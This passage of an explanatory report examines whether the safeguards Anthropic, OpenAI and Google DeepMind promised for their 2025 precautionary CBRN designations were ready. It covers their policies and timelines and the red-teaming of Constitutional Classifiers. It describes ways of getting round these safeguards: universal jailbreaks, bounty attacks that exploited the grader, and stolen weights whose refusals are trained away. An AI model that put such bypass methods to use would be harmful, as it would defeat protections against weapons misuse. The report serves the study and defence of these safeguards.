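# Were the required safeguards ready when AI developers made precautionary capability designations in 2025?

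## The 2025 designations and the protections they required

A precautionary capability designation is an AI developer's decision to treat a new model as having reached a dangerous level of ability because the developer cannot rule it out. Anthropic and OpenAI made such decisions between May and August 2025, and Google DeepMind took a similar step under its own scheme. In all three cases, the concern was that the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. None of the companies had established that its model could do this, but each announced stronger protections.

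The promises behind those announcements are voluntary. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that studies severe risks from AI, reports that companies began publishing safety policies containing such promises in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies, and twelve had published them by December 2025.

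### Thresholds and the two kinds of protection

Each policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger protections become mandatory. Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons is CBRN-3. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. A model reaches OpenAI's threshold, High capability, when it gives a novice meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the relevant one, CBRN Uplift 1, when it substantially increases the ability of a person with few resources to cause a mass casualty event, compared with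 using no generative AI.

Developers divided the protections into two kinds. Misuse safeguards stop users of a released model from getting dangerous help. They include training the model to refuse, classifiers (separate models that read the traffic and block dangerous content), monitoring and account bans. Weight security protects the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft.

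Security and deployment safeguards cannot replace each other. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report that accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4, argues that a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers and monitors. The thief could probably also remove the model's refusals with a little further training. Security does not stop a customer from using a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards. Developers worry most about a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that reliably defeats the safeguards across most questions in a dangerous field, because building a weapon takes many steps and many conversations. To find such weaknesses, they rely on red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system.

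### The four models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which combines a Deployment Standard against misuse with a Security Standard against theft. All its earlier models had run under the weaker ASL-2. Claude Opus 4 had clearly outscored its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on proxy tests for weapons work, and some outside red-teamers told Anthropic that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic was still evaluating whether the model needed ASL-3 and reserved the right to return to ASL-2.

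Anthropic's announcement presented the precautionary designation as a proactive choice to err on the side of caution, but the company's policy left it less room to choose than that suggests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), or RSP, requires the company to show that a model is far enough below a threshold. If it cannot show this, it must act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Once Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, it had to meet the whole standard, as it would have after a positive finding. The word "precautionary" refers only to the state of the evidence about the model.

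OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web, runs code and carries out tasks for users. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classed as High for biological risk. OpenAI wrote that it lacked definitive evidence of the dangerous ability and had chosen a precautionary approach. The post *ChatGPT Agent*, by an outside analyst who keeps a website on AI companies' safety claims, noted that the product scored about the same on OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had not treated as High. If the analyst's comparison is right, the July designation was due more to a change in OpenAI's caution than to a jump in its models' abilities.

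Google DeepMind declared less about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think than the other two developers did about their models. A result past a set alert threshold in its early warning evaluations is an early warning alert, which means that a model may be nearing a Critical Capability Level. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, stated that the model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift 1. Whether it had reached the level itself remained open, pending more evaluation. Eight internal and seven external experts had tested the model on specific attack scenarios, and they estimated that it gave substantial help with some parts of an attack compared with web searches. It did not consistently get a user through every difficult step. Google DeepMind wrote that it had added mitigations because it could not rule out that the model had reached the level, but it did not write that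 it would treat the model as having reached it.

Google first released Deep Think to a small audience, subscribers to Google AI Ultra (*Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, 2025).

On 7 August OpenAI released GPT-5, which sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) designated the reasoning model High, in the same words the company had used for ChatGPT agent. The reasoning model was also the first High model OpenAI offered through its API, which other companies use to build models into their own products. That made the safeguards harder to run, because OpenAI often cannot see who the end user is.

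| Date (2025) | Model | Threshold | Developer's wording | Protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Claude Opus 4 | CBRN-3 | "we could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" | ASL-3 Deployment and Security Standards |
| 17 July | ChatGPT agent | High (biological and chemical) | no "definitive evidence"; "a precautionary approach" | High misuse safeguards and security controls |
| 1 August | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN Uplift 1, alert threshold only | "More evaluation needed to determine if CCL reached" | Added misuse mitigations; security level that Google DeepMind said it already met |
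| 7 August | GPT-5 thinking | High (biological and chemical) | as for ChatGPT agent | as for ChatGPT agent, with extra controls for the API |

Later in 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 under ASL-3, and OpenAI kept the High safeguards on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

### What Anthropic had promised

The ASL-3 Deployment Standard requires Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". The policy breaks this requirement into seven criteria, and in May 2025 Anthropic published the measures it was counting towards each.

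| Criterion | What Anthropic has to do | Measures it listed for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Make a compelling case that it has mapped the ways an adversary could misuse the system catastrophically | Consultation with biosecurity experts |
| Defence in depth | Build layers, each able to catch what slipped past the one before | Classifiers, offline monitoring, bug bounty, threat intelligence |
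| Red-teaming | Demonstrate that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to extract seriously useful help consistently | Red-teaming in development and before deployment, bug bounty |
| Rapid remediation | Show that it will find and fix jailbreaks before they add meaningfully to an attacker's ability | Retraining classifiers on variants of each new jailbreak |
| Monitoring | Specify in advance what evidence would show that risk is within the accepted range, and review it regularly | Offline monitoring, bug bounty, threat intelligence |
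| Trusted users | Set rules for giving vetted users a less restricted version, with equivalent controls | Vetting and targeted exemptions |
| Third-party environments | Document that the model meets the other criteria on partners' platforms | The same classifiers and access rules on every platform |

Anthropic's protections rely mainly on Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that read inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous content. They are named for the written rules, or constitution, from which Anthropic generates their training examples. At launch they covered only biological weapons, although CBRN-3 also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

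Anthropic's announcement had also narrowed the aim of the new measures, excluding jailbreaks that are not universal and single facts that anyone can look up. Getting one forbidden answer out of Claude Opus 4 therefore does not show a breach of the standard. The red-teaming criterion compares the harmful help a model gives with that of "other available tools", so it becomes easier to meet as rival products become more capable.

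The ASL-3 Security Standard instead requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope are hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, the company's own employees, and state programmes that attack broadly without specifically targeting Anthropic. The standard does not cover state programmes that do target Anthropic, or roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build novel attacks on unknown software flaws. Anthropic excludes them because further testing should confirm that the model would not add much to what they can already do.

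The ASL-3 standard covers threats from "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people without access to the systems that process model weights. It does not cover "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time.

Anthropic must meet four security criteria. It must model the threats. It must follow established security frameworks, covering access controls, the integrity of its software and hardware supply chains, monitoring, and adequate staffing. It must plan audits that include independent validation and testing by expert red-teamers. It must also document that partners who host the model meet the same criteria.

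The policy also covers cases where Anthropic needs ASL-3 protections but does not have them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, may approve interim measures that give the same level of assurance by simpler means, such as blocking the model's answers in one field. If those measures fall short, Anthropic has promised to withdraw the model and, where security is the problem, to delete the weights. It expected that such steps "should rarely be necessary". Releasing a model before the ASL-3 protections were ready would therefore have breached the policy only if Anthropic had no equivalent substitute in place.

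### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind had promised

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) requires misuse safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before a High model is deployed externally. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For every plausible known route to such harm, OpenAI must argue at least one of three things: that users cannot get the ability out of the model, that monitors will catch them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that only trustworthy people have access. The framework's example safeguards include refusal training, automatic blocking, identity checks and human review, but OpenAI states that the examples are not a definitive checklist.

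OpenAI did write a binding list of security controls for High models. The list requires systematic threat modelling, layered defences, tightly limited access with multi-factor authentication, reviewed and approved changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock incident response, and regular third-party audits. The controls apply both during development and after release. But OpenAI does not specify in the list which attackers they should stop. It refers to "external and internal adversaries", which leaves unclear whether these include a foreign intelligence service or an employee with access to the weights.

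OpenAI's framework has no rule like Anthropic's for a model whose status is uncertain. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, can find that a model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper testing. Treating a model as High without definitive evidence was OpenAI's own addition. When it did so, the company stated that it was activating the associated safeguards, so its written test for High applies to both releases. One clause in the framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

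Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 4 February, governed Deep Think. It lists preparing mitigation plans in advance among the core components of such a framework. In introducing this version, Google DeepMind (2025) highlighted "Security Level recommendations" for each Critical Capability Level and a more consistent procedure for applying deployment mitigations. By August, the Deep Think model card described RAND SL2 as "required" for CBRN Uplift 1, rather than recommended, and stated that Google DeepMind already met it. SL2 is the second of five levels on a scale for protecting model weights that RAND, a research institute, published in 2024.

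For misuse risks, Google DeepMind uses a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. The company prepared one for Deep Think, and its internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the case before launch. The mitigations supporting it resemble Anthropic's and OpenAI's: threat modelling, interventions that keep the model from giving dangerous answers, automated monitoring with human review, account bans, and red-teaming of all these measures. Google DeepMind has published the list of mitigations and its conclusion, but not the argument connecting them.

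### No pass mark, and no outside judge

None of the three companies set a numerical threshold for success. Anthropic's red-teaming criterion does not specify how many hours testers should spend, what access they should have or what result would count as a failure. Anthropic acknowledged this in a footnote, explaining that any principled pass mark depends on factors such as how good the monitoring is and how fast the company can respond to a jailbreak. The nearest thing to a target in its standards is an expectation that 5 to 10 per cent of its staff will work on security. OpenAI's framework commits the company to choosing an efficacy threshold for each safeguard but gives no figures. Google DeepMind's model card reports only that, on the basis of an internal safety case, the mitigations address the risks the company had identified.

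Anthropic's explanation is partly persuasive. A jailbreak that takes experts a week to find is a serious failure if it then works for a year but a minor one if the company fixes it the next day, and a single number for the red-teaming would miss that difference. There was also no agreed standard to adopt, since companies and researchers had reached no consensus on what counts as an acceptable level of risk (METR, 2025). But without a pass mark, almost any test result can be compatible with compliance. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI accepted that people might discover unknown universal jailbreaks after release. It concluded that the risk was sufficiently minimised, mainly because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, users who tried might lose their accounts, and the company expected to respond quickly. That judgement may well be sound, but there was no published criterion that could have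 shown it to be wrong.

The companies also judge for themselves whether their safeguards are adequate. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the safeguards meet the standard, and they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, before going ahead. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members and can act without the group, but the board has a committee to review the leaders' decisions and may reverse them. At Google DeepMind, the same council reviews the evidence and decides whether to release the model.

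Outsiders have some role in testing these protections, but they advise and cannot withhold approval. Anthropic's security criteria call for independent testing, and OpenAI gave government institutes in the United States and Britain early access to GPT-5 to test its safeguards. The same post, *ChatGPT Agent*, complained that OpenAI had not said whether it claimed to have High security controls in place, and added that the standard was so vague that such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quoted a similar remark from the newsletter Transformer, that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies".

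### Three senses of "ready"

There is no external verdict on whether the safeguards were ready, so the question has to be more precise. It has three answers for each safeguard, and they can differ.

A safeguard was *in place* if it was working for the released model on the day of release. Company documents are usually enough to determine this, though a safeguard may be in place only in rough form. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it described its limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights as "preliminary".

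A safeguard was *tested as shipped* if people had tried to defeat it in the form that users received. Developers commonly test a release candidate, the version of a model or safeguard that they expect to ship, which can change before launch. A test of a different version, or with a different model, is weaker evidence. For instance, before Claude Opus 4 launched, Anthropic paid outside researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in its new classifiers, but the researchers tested them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

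A safeguard *met the earlier standard* if it satisfied the requirement as the developer had written it before the warning, meaning before it had reason to expect that its next models would approach the threshold. This matters because companies write their own requirements and can revise them, so a safeguard may comply on release day because the company improved it or because the company changed the text. Google DeepMind's framework was six months old when Deep Think came out. OpenAI's was three months old when ChatGPT agent came out, but OpenAI had already written in it that it was on the cusp of systems able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm, so the text is no older than the warning. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which changed the clause on insiders, took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4.

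## The dated record of warnings and preparation

In a launch announcement, a protection finished the week before release can look the same as one that had been running for a year. The developers' dated documents help distinguish the two by establishing the order of events and the number of days between a warning and the release that followed. They cannot show whether a warning caused the later work or how good that work was, and they omit anything a company did without publishing. A published warning also marks only the latest date by which the company knew, because its staff may have seen the same test results weeks earlier.

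### Anthropic before February 2025

Anthropic defined ASL-3 about twenty months before first applying it. In version 1.0 of its policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) defined an ASL-3 model as one that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. It wrote that it was "currently preparing" the matching protections, which it expected to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two. It saw a real risk that the generation after Claude 2, its model at the time, would need them. Claude Opus 4 came out 611 days after the policy took effect, within the forecast period.

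The company also committed to pausing training or delaying a release whenever its models became too capable for its existing protections, and to managing its finances so that it could afford to do so. Under these commitments, a shortage of time would not have excused a weak safeguard in 2025, even though it might explain one.

Parts of the 2023 text were easier to check than the text that replaced it. Anthropic said it would have world-class experts attack the safeguards, and expected this to take at least many dozens of hours for each topic. The topics had to include extreme CBRN risks and cybersecurity. The company would keep the inputs and outputs of ASL-3 models for at least 30 days. It would promptly fix any dangerous jailbreak it learned of, for example within half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. The Deployment Standard that applied to Claude Opus 4 contains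 none of these figures.

Anthropic's (2026) list of policy versions helps date the removal of the figures. According to the list, version 2.1 (31 March 2025) changed the list of capability thresholds, and version 2.2 changed only the footnote on insiders. That leaves version 2.0 (15 October 2024), when Anthropic wrote that a year's experience had taught it to build more flexibility into its policies. If this account is complete, the misuse criteria for Claude Opus 4 were 132 days old when Anthropic issued its warning in February 2025 and 219 days old on release day. Anthropic therefore made the misuse standard vaguer before the warning and did not change it afterwards.

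Version 1.0 also required Anthropic to secure an ASL-3 model before training it, but did not require the misuse safeguards until deployment. The company activated both the security and deployment standards when it launched the model in May 2025. Its launch report does not date the individual security controls, so readers cannot tell from it which were running during training.

On the day version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic published a note headed "Planned ASL-3 Safeguards". It called the plans non-binding and wrote that its teams were still building the misuse safeguards, which would have four layers:

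- Access controls would let vetted partners use a less restricted model, after checks on how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work was.
- Classifiers would read prompts and answers in real time, and would rescore an answer as the model wrote it.
- Slower monitoring would go over the text again with more computing power. In one version that Anthropic was considering, a small, cheap model would scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.
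- Staff would look for new jailbreaks, retrain the classifiers against them and, where they had no quick fix, adjust the model's prompting as a stopgap.

The note lists seventeen kinds of security control, from software inventories to fake model weights set out as bait for intruders. Anthropic wrote that many were already in place.

Other work came before the warning. In 2024 Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outside researchers to find weaknesses, and it later drew on the same researchers for its 2025 bounty. In January 2025 it published its research paper on Constitutional Classifiers, and a public challenge to break them followed. The paper's title refers to thousands of hours of red-teaming. The central idea of the ASL-3 misuse safeguards, and a research version that people had attacked at length, therefore existed before Anthropic told the public that its next model might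 need them.

### The 87 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet

On 24 February 2025, Anthropic warned in its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* of a "substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". It concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself was far enough below the thresholds to run under ASL-2. The model had given trial participants some help with harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Claude Opus 4 followed 87 days after the warning.

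In the same passage, Anthropic reported "significant progress towards ASL-3 readiness" without saying what remained. It also wrote that it was speeding up work on targeted classifiers and monitoring systems to improve its ASL-2 protections, so at least some of the work on the future ASL-3 layers already had a use on the current model.

Anthropic's staff probably knew earlier than the public did. The company had moved its dangerous-capability tests for this model into the training process and run them on six successive versions. It ran the trials with human participants on an earlier version and did not repeat them on the final one. The evidence behind the warning must therefore have been building up before 24 February. Anthropic gave no dates for the tests, so its exact lead time is unknown, but it was at least 87 days.

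After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to put the stronger protections on its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. Anthropic said it wanted to be able to apply the protections before they became compulsory, and to start early because it expected to need several rounds of refinement. Its May report described the decision but did not give the exact date.

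If the account is right, Anthropic chose the ASL-3 protections before it had a finding about Claude Opus 4, rather than assembling them hurriedly when the model scored higher than expected. But by the same account, although Anthropic had published a plan for these safeguards in October 2024, it committed to having them on a particular model only after 24 February 2025, when it had less than three months left.

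Before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties, to run its second bounty, which tested the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That bounty and other red-teaming found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic reported that it had found remedies for them. On release day, it converted the programme into a standing bounty on Claude Opus 4, so participants first attacked the classifiers on that model when customers were already using it.

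Between the research version and the launch, Anthropic had also cut the number of harmless requests that the classifiers blocked. This was a necessary part of getting the safeguards ready, because safeguards that block too much are hard to keep switched on. Such work seldom leaves a dated record. Anthropic wrote that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect", and it had already started on improvements, including automated red-teaming and more capable models to run the classifiers.

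### How much of the October plan had appeared by May

The October 2024 note lets readers compare a developer's plan with what the same developer reported seven months later. The table covers the four misuse layers and the security items that can be compared most clearly.

| Planned in October 2024 | Reported in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Less restricted access for vetted partners | A verification system; vetted users can get exemptions from some classifier actions |
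| Real-time classifiers on prompts and answers | Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Opus 4, for biological weapons only |
| Slower monitoring that escalates suspicious traffic | Offline monitoring, within limits on data retention and privacy |
| Jailbreak detection and rapid response | A procedure for strengthening the classifiers within days to weeks |
| Approval from more than one person for access to weights | Two-party control, with a physical key, a stated reason and a time limit |
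| Only approved software on staff devices | Software allowlisting on staff devices |
| Decoys, including fake model weights | Decoys among the monitoring measures |
| An Executive Risk Council to oversee security; sweeps for hidden surveillance devices | Neither appears in the list |
| No mention of limits on outgoing data | Preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights |

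By May, Anthropic had, by its own account, built roughly the four layers of misuse protection it sketched in October, but they were not all at the same stage. The October plan was meant to cover CBRN misuse in general, but in May Anthropic was still evaluating whether to extend the classifiers beyond biological weapons. Rapid response rested mainly on research showing that retraining on machine-written variants of a known jailbreak greatly reduced the success of similar attacks and, to a lesser degree, unfamiliar ones. Anthropic expected its new bounty to provide data on how quickly it could patch real jailbreaks. The rapid response layer was in place on 22 May, but the company had not yet measured how well it worked in a public release.

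The security half of the comparison is harder to interpret. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that many of the planned controls already existed, and in May 2025 that it had added more than 100 new ones. It did not date the controls, so some items in the right-hand column may be older than the plan. A measure could take a long time to put in place. Anthropic discussed two-party control in a July 2023 post, planned it in October 2024 and presented it as one of the main ASL-3 enhancements in May 2025, 22 months after the post, though a partial version may well have been in use in the meantime.

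A measure's absence from a list does little to show whether it was in place. Anthropic's May overview summarised familiar security measures only briefly and stated that it did not include every control, so the Executive Risk Council may have been left out. The limits on outgoing data are the measure Anthropic is most likely to have added after October, because it described them as experimental and did not include them in the earlier list.

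### OpenAI's warnings from early 2025

OpenAI began to warn in early 2025, in the document it published with deep research, its web-research tool. It published the second version of its framework on 15 April, 93 days before it released ChatGPT agent, and warned again a day later in the document that accompanied its reasoning model o3. By then it had also introduced a monitor for dangerous content. In the framework, OpenAI forecast more dangerous systems and explained that it had so far been confident its models were safe to deploy because its tests showed that even the most advanced were too limited to pose severe risks, even without safeguards. It said it would now need reliable safeguards, which called for "a new level of planning and coordination across the company".

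OpenAI was candid here that the basis for safety was changing. It had misuse safeguards before April 2025, but by its own reasoning, their failure would not have been catastrophic. In spring 2025 it expected that this would soon no longer be true, and it had three months before it released a model for which it could no longer make that argument.

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) gives the fullest account of how far the company's preparations had got. OpenAI published it on 18 June, 29 days before releasing ChatGPT agent. The company expected upcoming models to reach High capability in biology, and wrote that it was unacceptable to wait for a biological threat event before deciding what level of safeguards was sufficient. To follow the framework's rule on High models, it might have to delay a release, limit who could use the model or turn features off.

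OpenAI's June post described most of its safeguards as already running. The company trained its models to refuse openly harmful requests. For questions about biology with both peaceful and dangerous uses, it trained them to explain the science at a high level and withhold the step-by-step detail a novice would need. Monitors covered every product that used its most advanced models, blocked answers that looked unsafe, and sent cases to automated review and, where necessary, to people. Users could lose their accounts for misuse, and in egregious cases the company might notify the police. OpenAI listed access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, and monitoring as protections for its model weights.

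Red-teaming was still under way. OpenAI paired red-teamers with biologists for its most sophisticated tests because it had found that most expert red-teamers could not judge whether a biological answer was dangerous, and most biologists had little experience red-teaming models.

The post also reports that OpenAI had already put initial versions of the whole system on many current models, including o3, which it still rated below High. It had used that experience to improve the technical systems and "work out the kinks" in its human reviewers' workflows. Its board's safety committee had reviewed the approach.

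OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on release day, that the work built on "more than a year of efforts" in the biological and chemical domain. If so, the work began before mid-July 2024, at least nine months before the April 2025 framework. OpenAI did not say what it did in that year or when each safeguard took shape. This retrospective summary is weaker evidence than a plan published at the time, which outsiders could have compared with what the company later delivered. Other details in the card do support the claim of earlier work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had started attacking an earlier version of the safeguards on o3. OpenAI also tested its monitor on jailbreaks that a previous version had missed, so it had revised the monitor at least once after a failure.

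The July card, published 29 days after the June post, describes a written procedure for triaging and patching jailbreaks after release and a bug bounty for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI had mentioned neither in June, though it may already have been working on both. The bounty was public and began when the product launched, much like Anthropic's standing bounty on Claude Opus 4. As in June, OpenAI was still building its trusted access programme, which would give vetted institutions a less restricted model. This delay left no gap in protection, because nobody outside OpenAI could get the less restricted model through the programme until it opened.

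### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published its framework on 4 February 2025 and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think 178 days later, on 1 August. In the model card, the company reported the early warning alert for CBRN Uplift 1 together with the mitigations it had added, so the time between the warning and the response cannot be measured. Its own teams must have known about the alert sooner, because they had time to prepare a safety case. Although an alert is meant to give advance notice, readers of the card learned of this one only when the product was released.

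### Lead times compared

| Release in 2025 | Earlier event | Days before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 22 May | Anthropic defines ASL-3 | 611 |
| | Anthropic publishes its planned ASL-3 safeguards | 219 |
| | Anthropic warns that its next model may need ASL-3 | 87 |
| ChatGPT agent, 17 July | OpenAI starts its biological and chemical safeguards work, by its own account | more than 365 |
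| | OpenAI publishes the second version of its framework | 93 |
| | OpenAI forecasts High models in biology | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 1 August | Google DeepMind publishes version 2.0 of its framework | 178 |
| | Google DeepMind reports the alert | 0 |
| GPT-5 thinking, 7 August | OpenAI publishes the second version of its framework | 114 |
| | OpenAI first applies its High safeguards, to ChatGPT agent | 21 |

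Anthropic and OpenAI each had about three months between a formal warning and the release, counting from Anthropic's February system card and OpenAI's April framework. Both companies had longer than that to prepare. Anthropic designed its misuse safeguards, did its classifier research and ran its first bounty before the warning, while its firm commitment to protect the next model and the bounty on the ASL-3 classifiers came after it. OpenAI's biological threat work came before the framework, by the company's account, and its safeguards on o3 were running by mid-June at the latest. Neither company dated its monitoring or weight security precisely enough to show whether they came before or after its warning.

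Anthropic used its lead time to publish its plan and research and to invite outsiders to attack its classifiers, but Claude Opus 4 was its first release under the full ASL-3 standard. OpenAI published less detail in advance but ran early versions of its monitors and human review on ordinary traffic to less capable models before it depended on them. A developer with a year's notice had time to test with both public attacks, which are better at exposing jailbreaks, and ordinary traffic, which is better at exposing false alarms and overloaded reviewers.

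## Tests of Anthropic's misuse safeguards before release

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used paid outsiders, a public contest and automated attacks to test several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the main layer of its misuse safeguards. Customers never used most of those versions, so interpreting each test requires knowing which classifiers were attacked, which model they protected and what the questions were about.

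### How Constitutional Classifiers work

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will still answer many of them if the user disguises them well. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a large set of machine-written jailbreak attempts. The model blocked 14 per cent by refusal alone. When the researchers added separate models that only judge text, the system blocked more than 95 per cent.

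Building the classifiers starts with a constitution that lists what to allow and what to block. For example, it might allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. For the launch version, Anthropic used three categories: prohibited uses, uses that could be legitimate but touch on its threat models, and clearly harmless uses. If the constitution leaves out harmless uses, the classifiers block far too much.

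Researchers then generate training examples with a "helpful-only" language model, one trained to be useful but not trained to refuse. It writes questions for every category in the constitution, with both harmful and harmless answers. The researchers produce more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they use another model to generate new attacks. They also add harmless text collected from contractors so that the classifiers learn what ordinary requests look like.

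With this material they train two classifiers. The input classifier judges the user's whole prompt. The output classifier has a harder task, because users see an answer while the model is still writing it. After every token (a word or piece of a word) it has to estimate whether the finished answer will be harmful. For an answer of T tokens with a label y, which is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not, training minimises

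λ · L_next + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T

where p_t is the classifier's estimate after the first t tokens. BCE, binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. L_next is the usual penalty for mispredicting the next token; it keeps the training stable, and λ sets its weight. In use, the system cannot take back a decision to stop an answer, so what counts is the highest estimate so far. Sharma and colleagues allowed for this by gradually replacing p_t, as training went on, with the running maximum.

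Someone must still choose the score at which the system intervenes, and a low threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests, such as chemistry homework. Sharma and colleagues' first prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. An improved version, with a constitution limited to chemical weapons, refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than Claude did without classifiers and required 23.7 per cent more computation. A version with the same improvements and the wider CBRN constitution had a false-refusal rate of about 1.74 per cent.

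### What stands behind the classifiers

Only Claude's refusals and the two classifiers can stop an answer before the user sees it. The other layers help Anthropic detect problems and fix them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of the assessment that its policy requires, describes how each layer is meant to work.

Offline monitoring, the slower second check on conversations, can reveal jailbreaks in use and be used to estimate how often the real-time system fails. Outside firms watch public forums and black markets for universal jailbreaks and leaked access keys, especially those of organisations exempt from the classifiers. Anthropic manually vets those organisations for legitimacy, their record of following its rules and information security.

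The bug bounty pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic calculated that if a skilled person needs about 50 hours to find a good one, the top reward comes to $520 an hour. The scheme depends on the reward being a better deal than selling the jailbreak, so the company planned to compare its rewards with black-market prices.

Once Anthropic knows of a jailbreak, it can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days, but a flaw in the underlying design could take weeks or months to fix. Relying on these fixes assumes that an attacker needs the model's help for a long time, because finding the jailbreak a week later would be too late if a single conversation were enough.

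### The first study

Sharma and colleagues tested the prototype through a HackerOne bounty that paid up to $15,000 a report. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked. Participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by the prototype, to answer ten questions about CBRN weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with what a helpful-only model would have given and counted it as a success if it earned at least half the score.

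None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions at that level, though nine had answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report had more than five answers, and no participant had more than six even across all their reports. The headline figure of over 3,000 hours comes from the low end of the 90 per cent interval, which ran from 3,242 to 7,417 hours around a central estimate of 4,720. The researchers based the estimate on usage logs and calibrated it against participants' own reports of their time, which may make it too high.

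The result was strong, but the prototype was robust partly because it refused nearly half of all requests, which made it too restrictive to use. Participants also earned their reward for answers with half the detail, so they had no reason to push further. On the other hand, the best reports mostly exploited the grader, for example by submitting very long answers, so some successful attacks were probably less useful to a weapon-maker than their scores suggest.

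An error in the software around the output classifier caused one report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, so harmful text still reached them. A safeguard that passes its tests can fail in the same way when a company connects it to a live product.

The study also compared the layers of protection on a sample of the participants' own prompts. A helpful-only model gave harmful answers about 16 per cent of the time. Refusal training lowered this only to 14 per cent. Adding the input classifier brought it down to 2 per cent, and adding the output classifier to 0.5 per cent. Nearly all of the protection against people trying to get around the safeguards came from the classifiers, so a weakness in them would matter far more than a weakness in Claude's own refusals.

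Willison (2025), a programmer with a widely read blog, was disappointed that the researchers had made a single universal jailbreak the goal. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. His criticism of the headline is fair, since "no universal jailbreak" can be true even though nine reports contained answers to most of the questions. But the researchers did publish those partial results, and they focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one needs reliable help at nearly every step.

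The researchers illustrated the reason with a simple model in which weapons work is a chain of steps and the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each. The chance of getting detailed answers at all of ten steps would be 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 per cent. They warned that the model treats the steps as independent. With a universal jailbreak the steps are not independent, because whatever gets past the classifiers at one step will usually get past them at the next.

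### The public challenge

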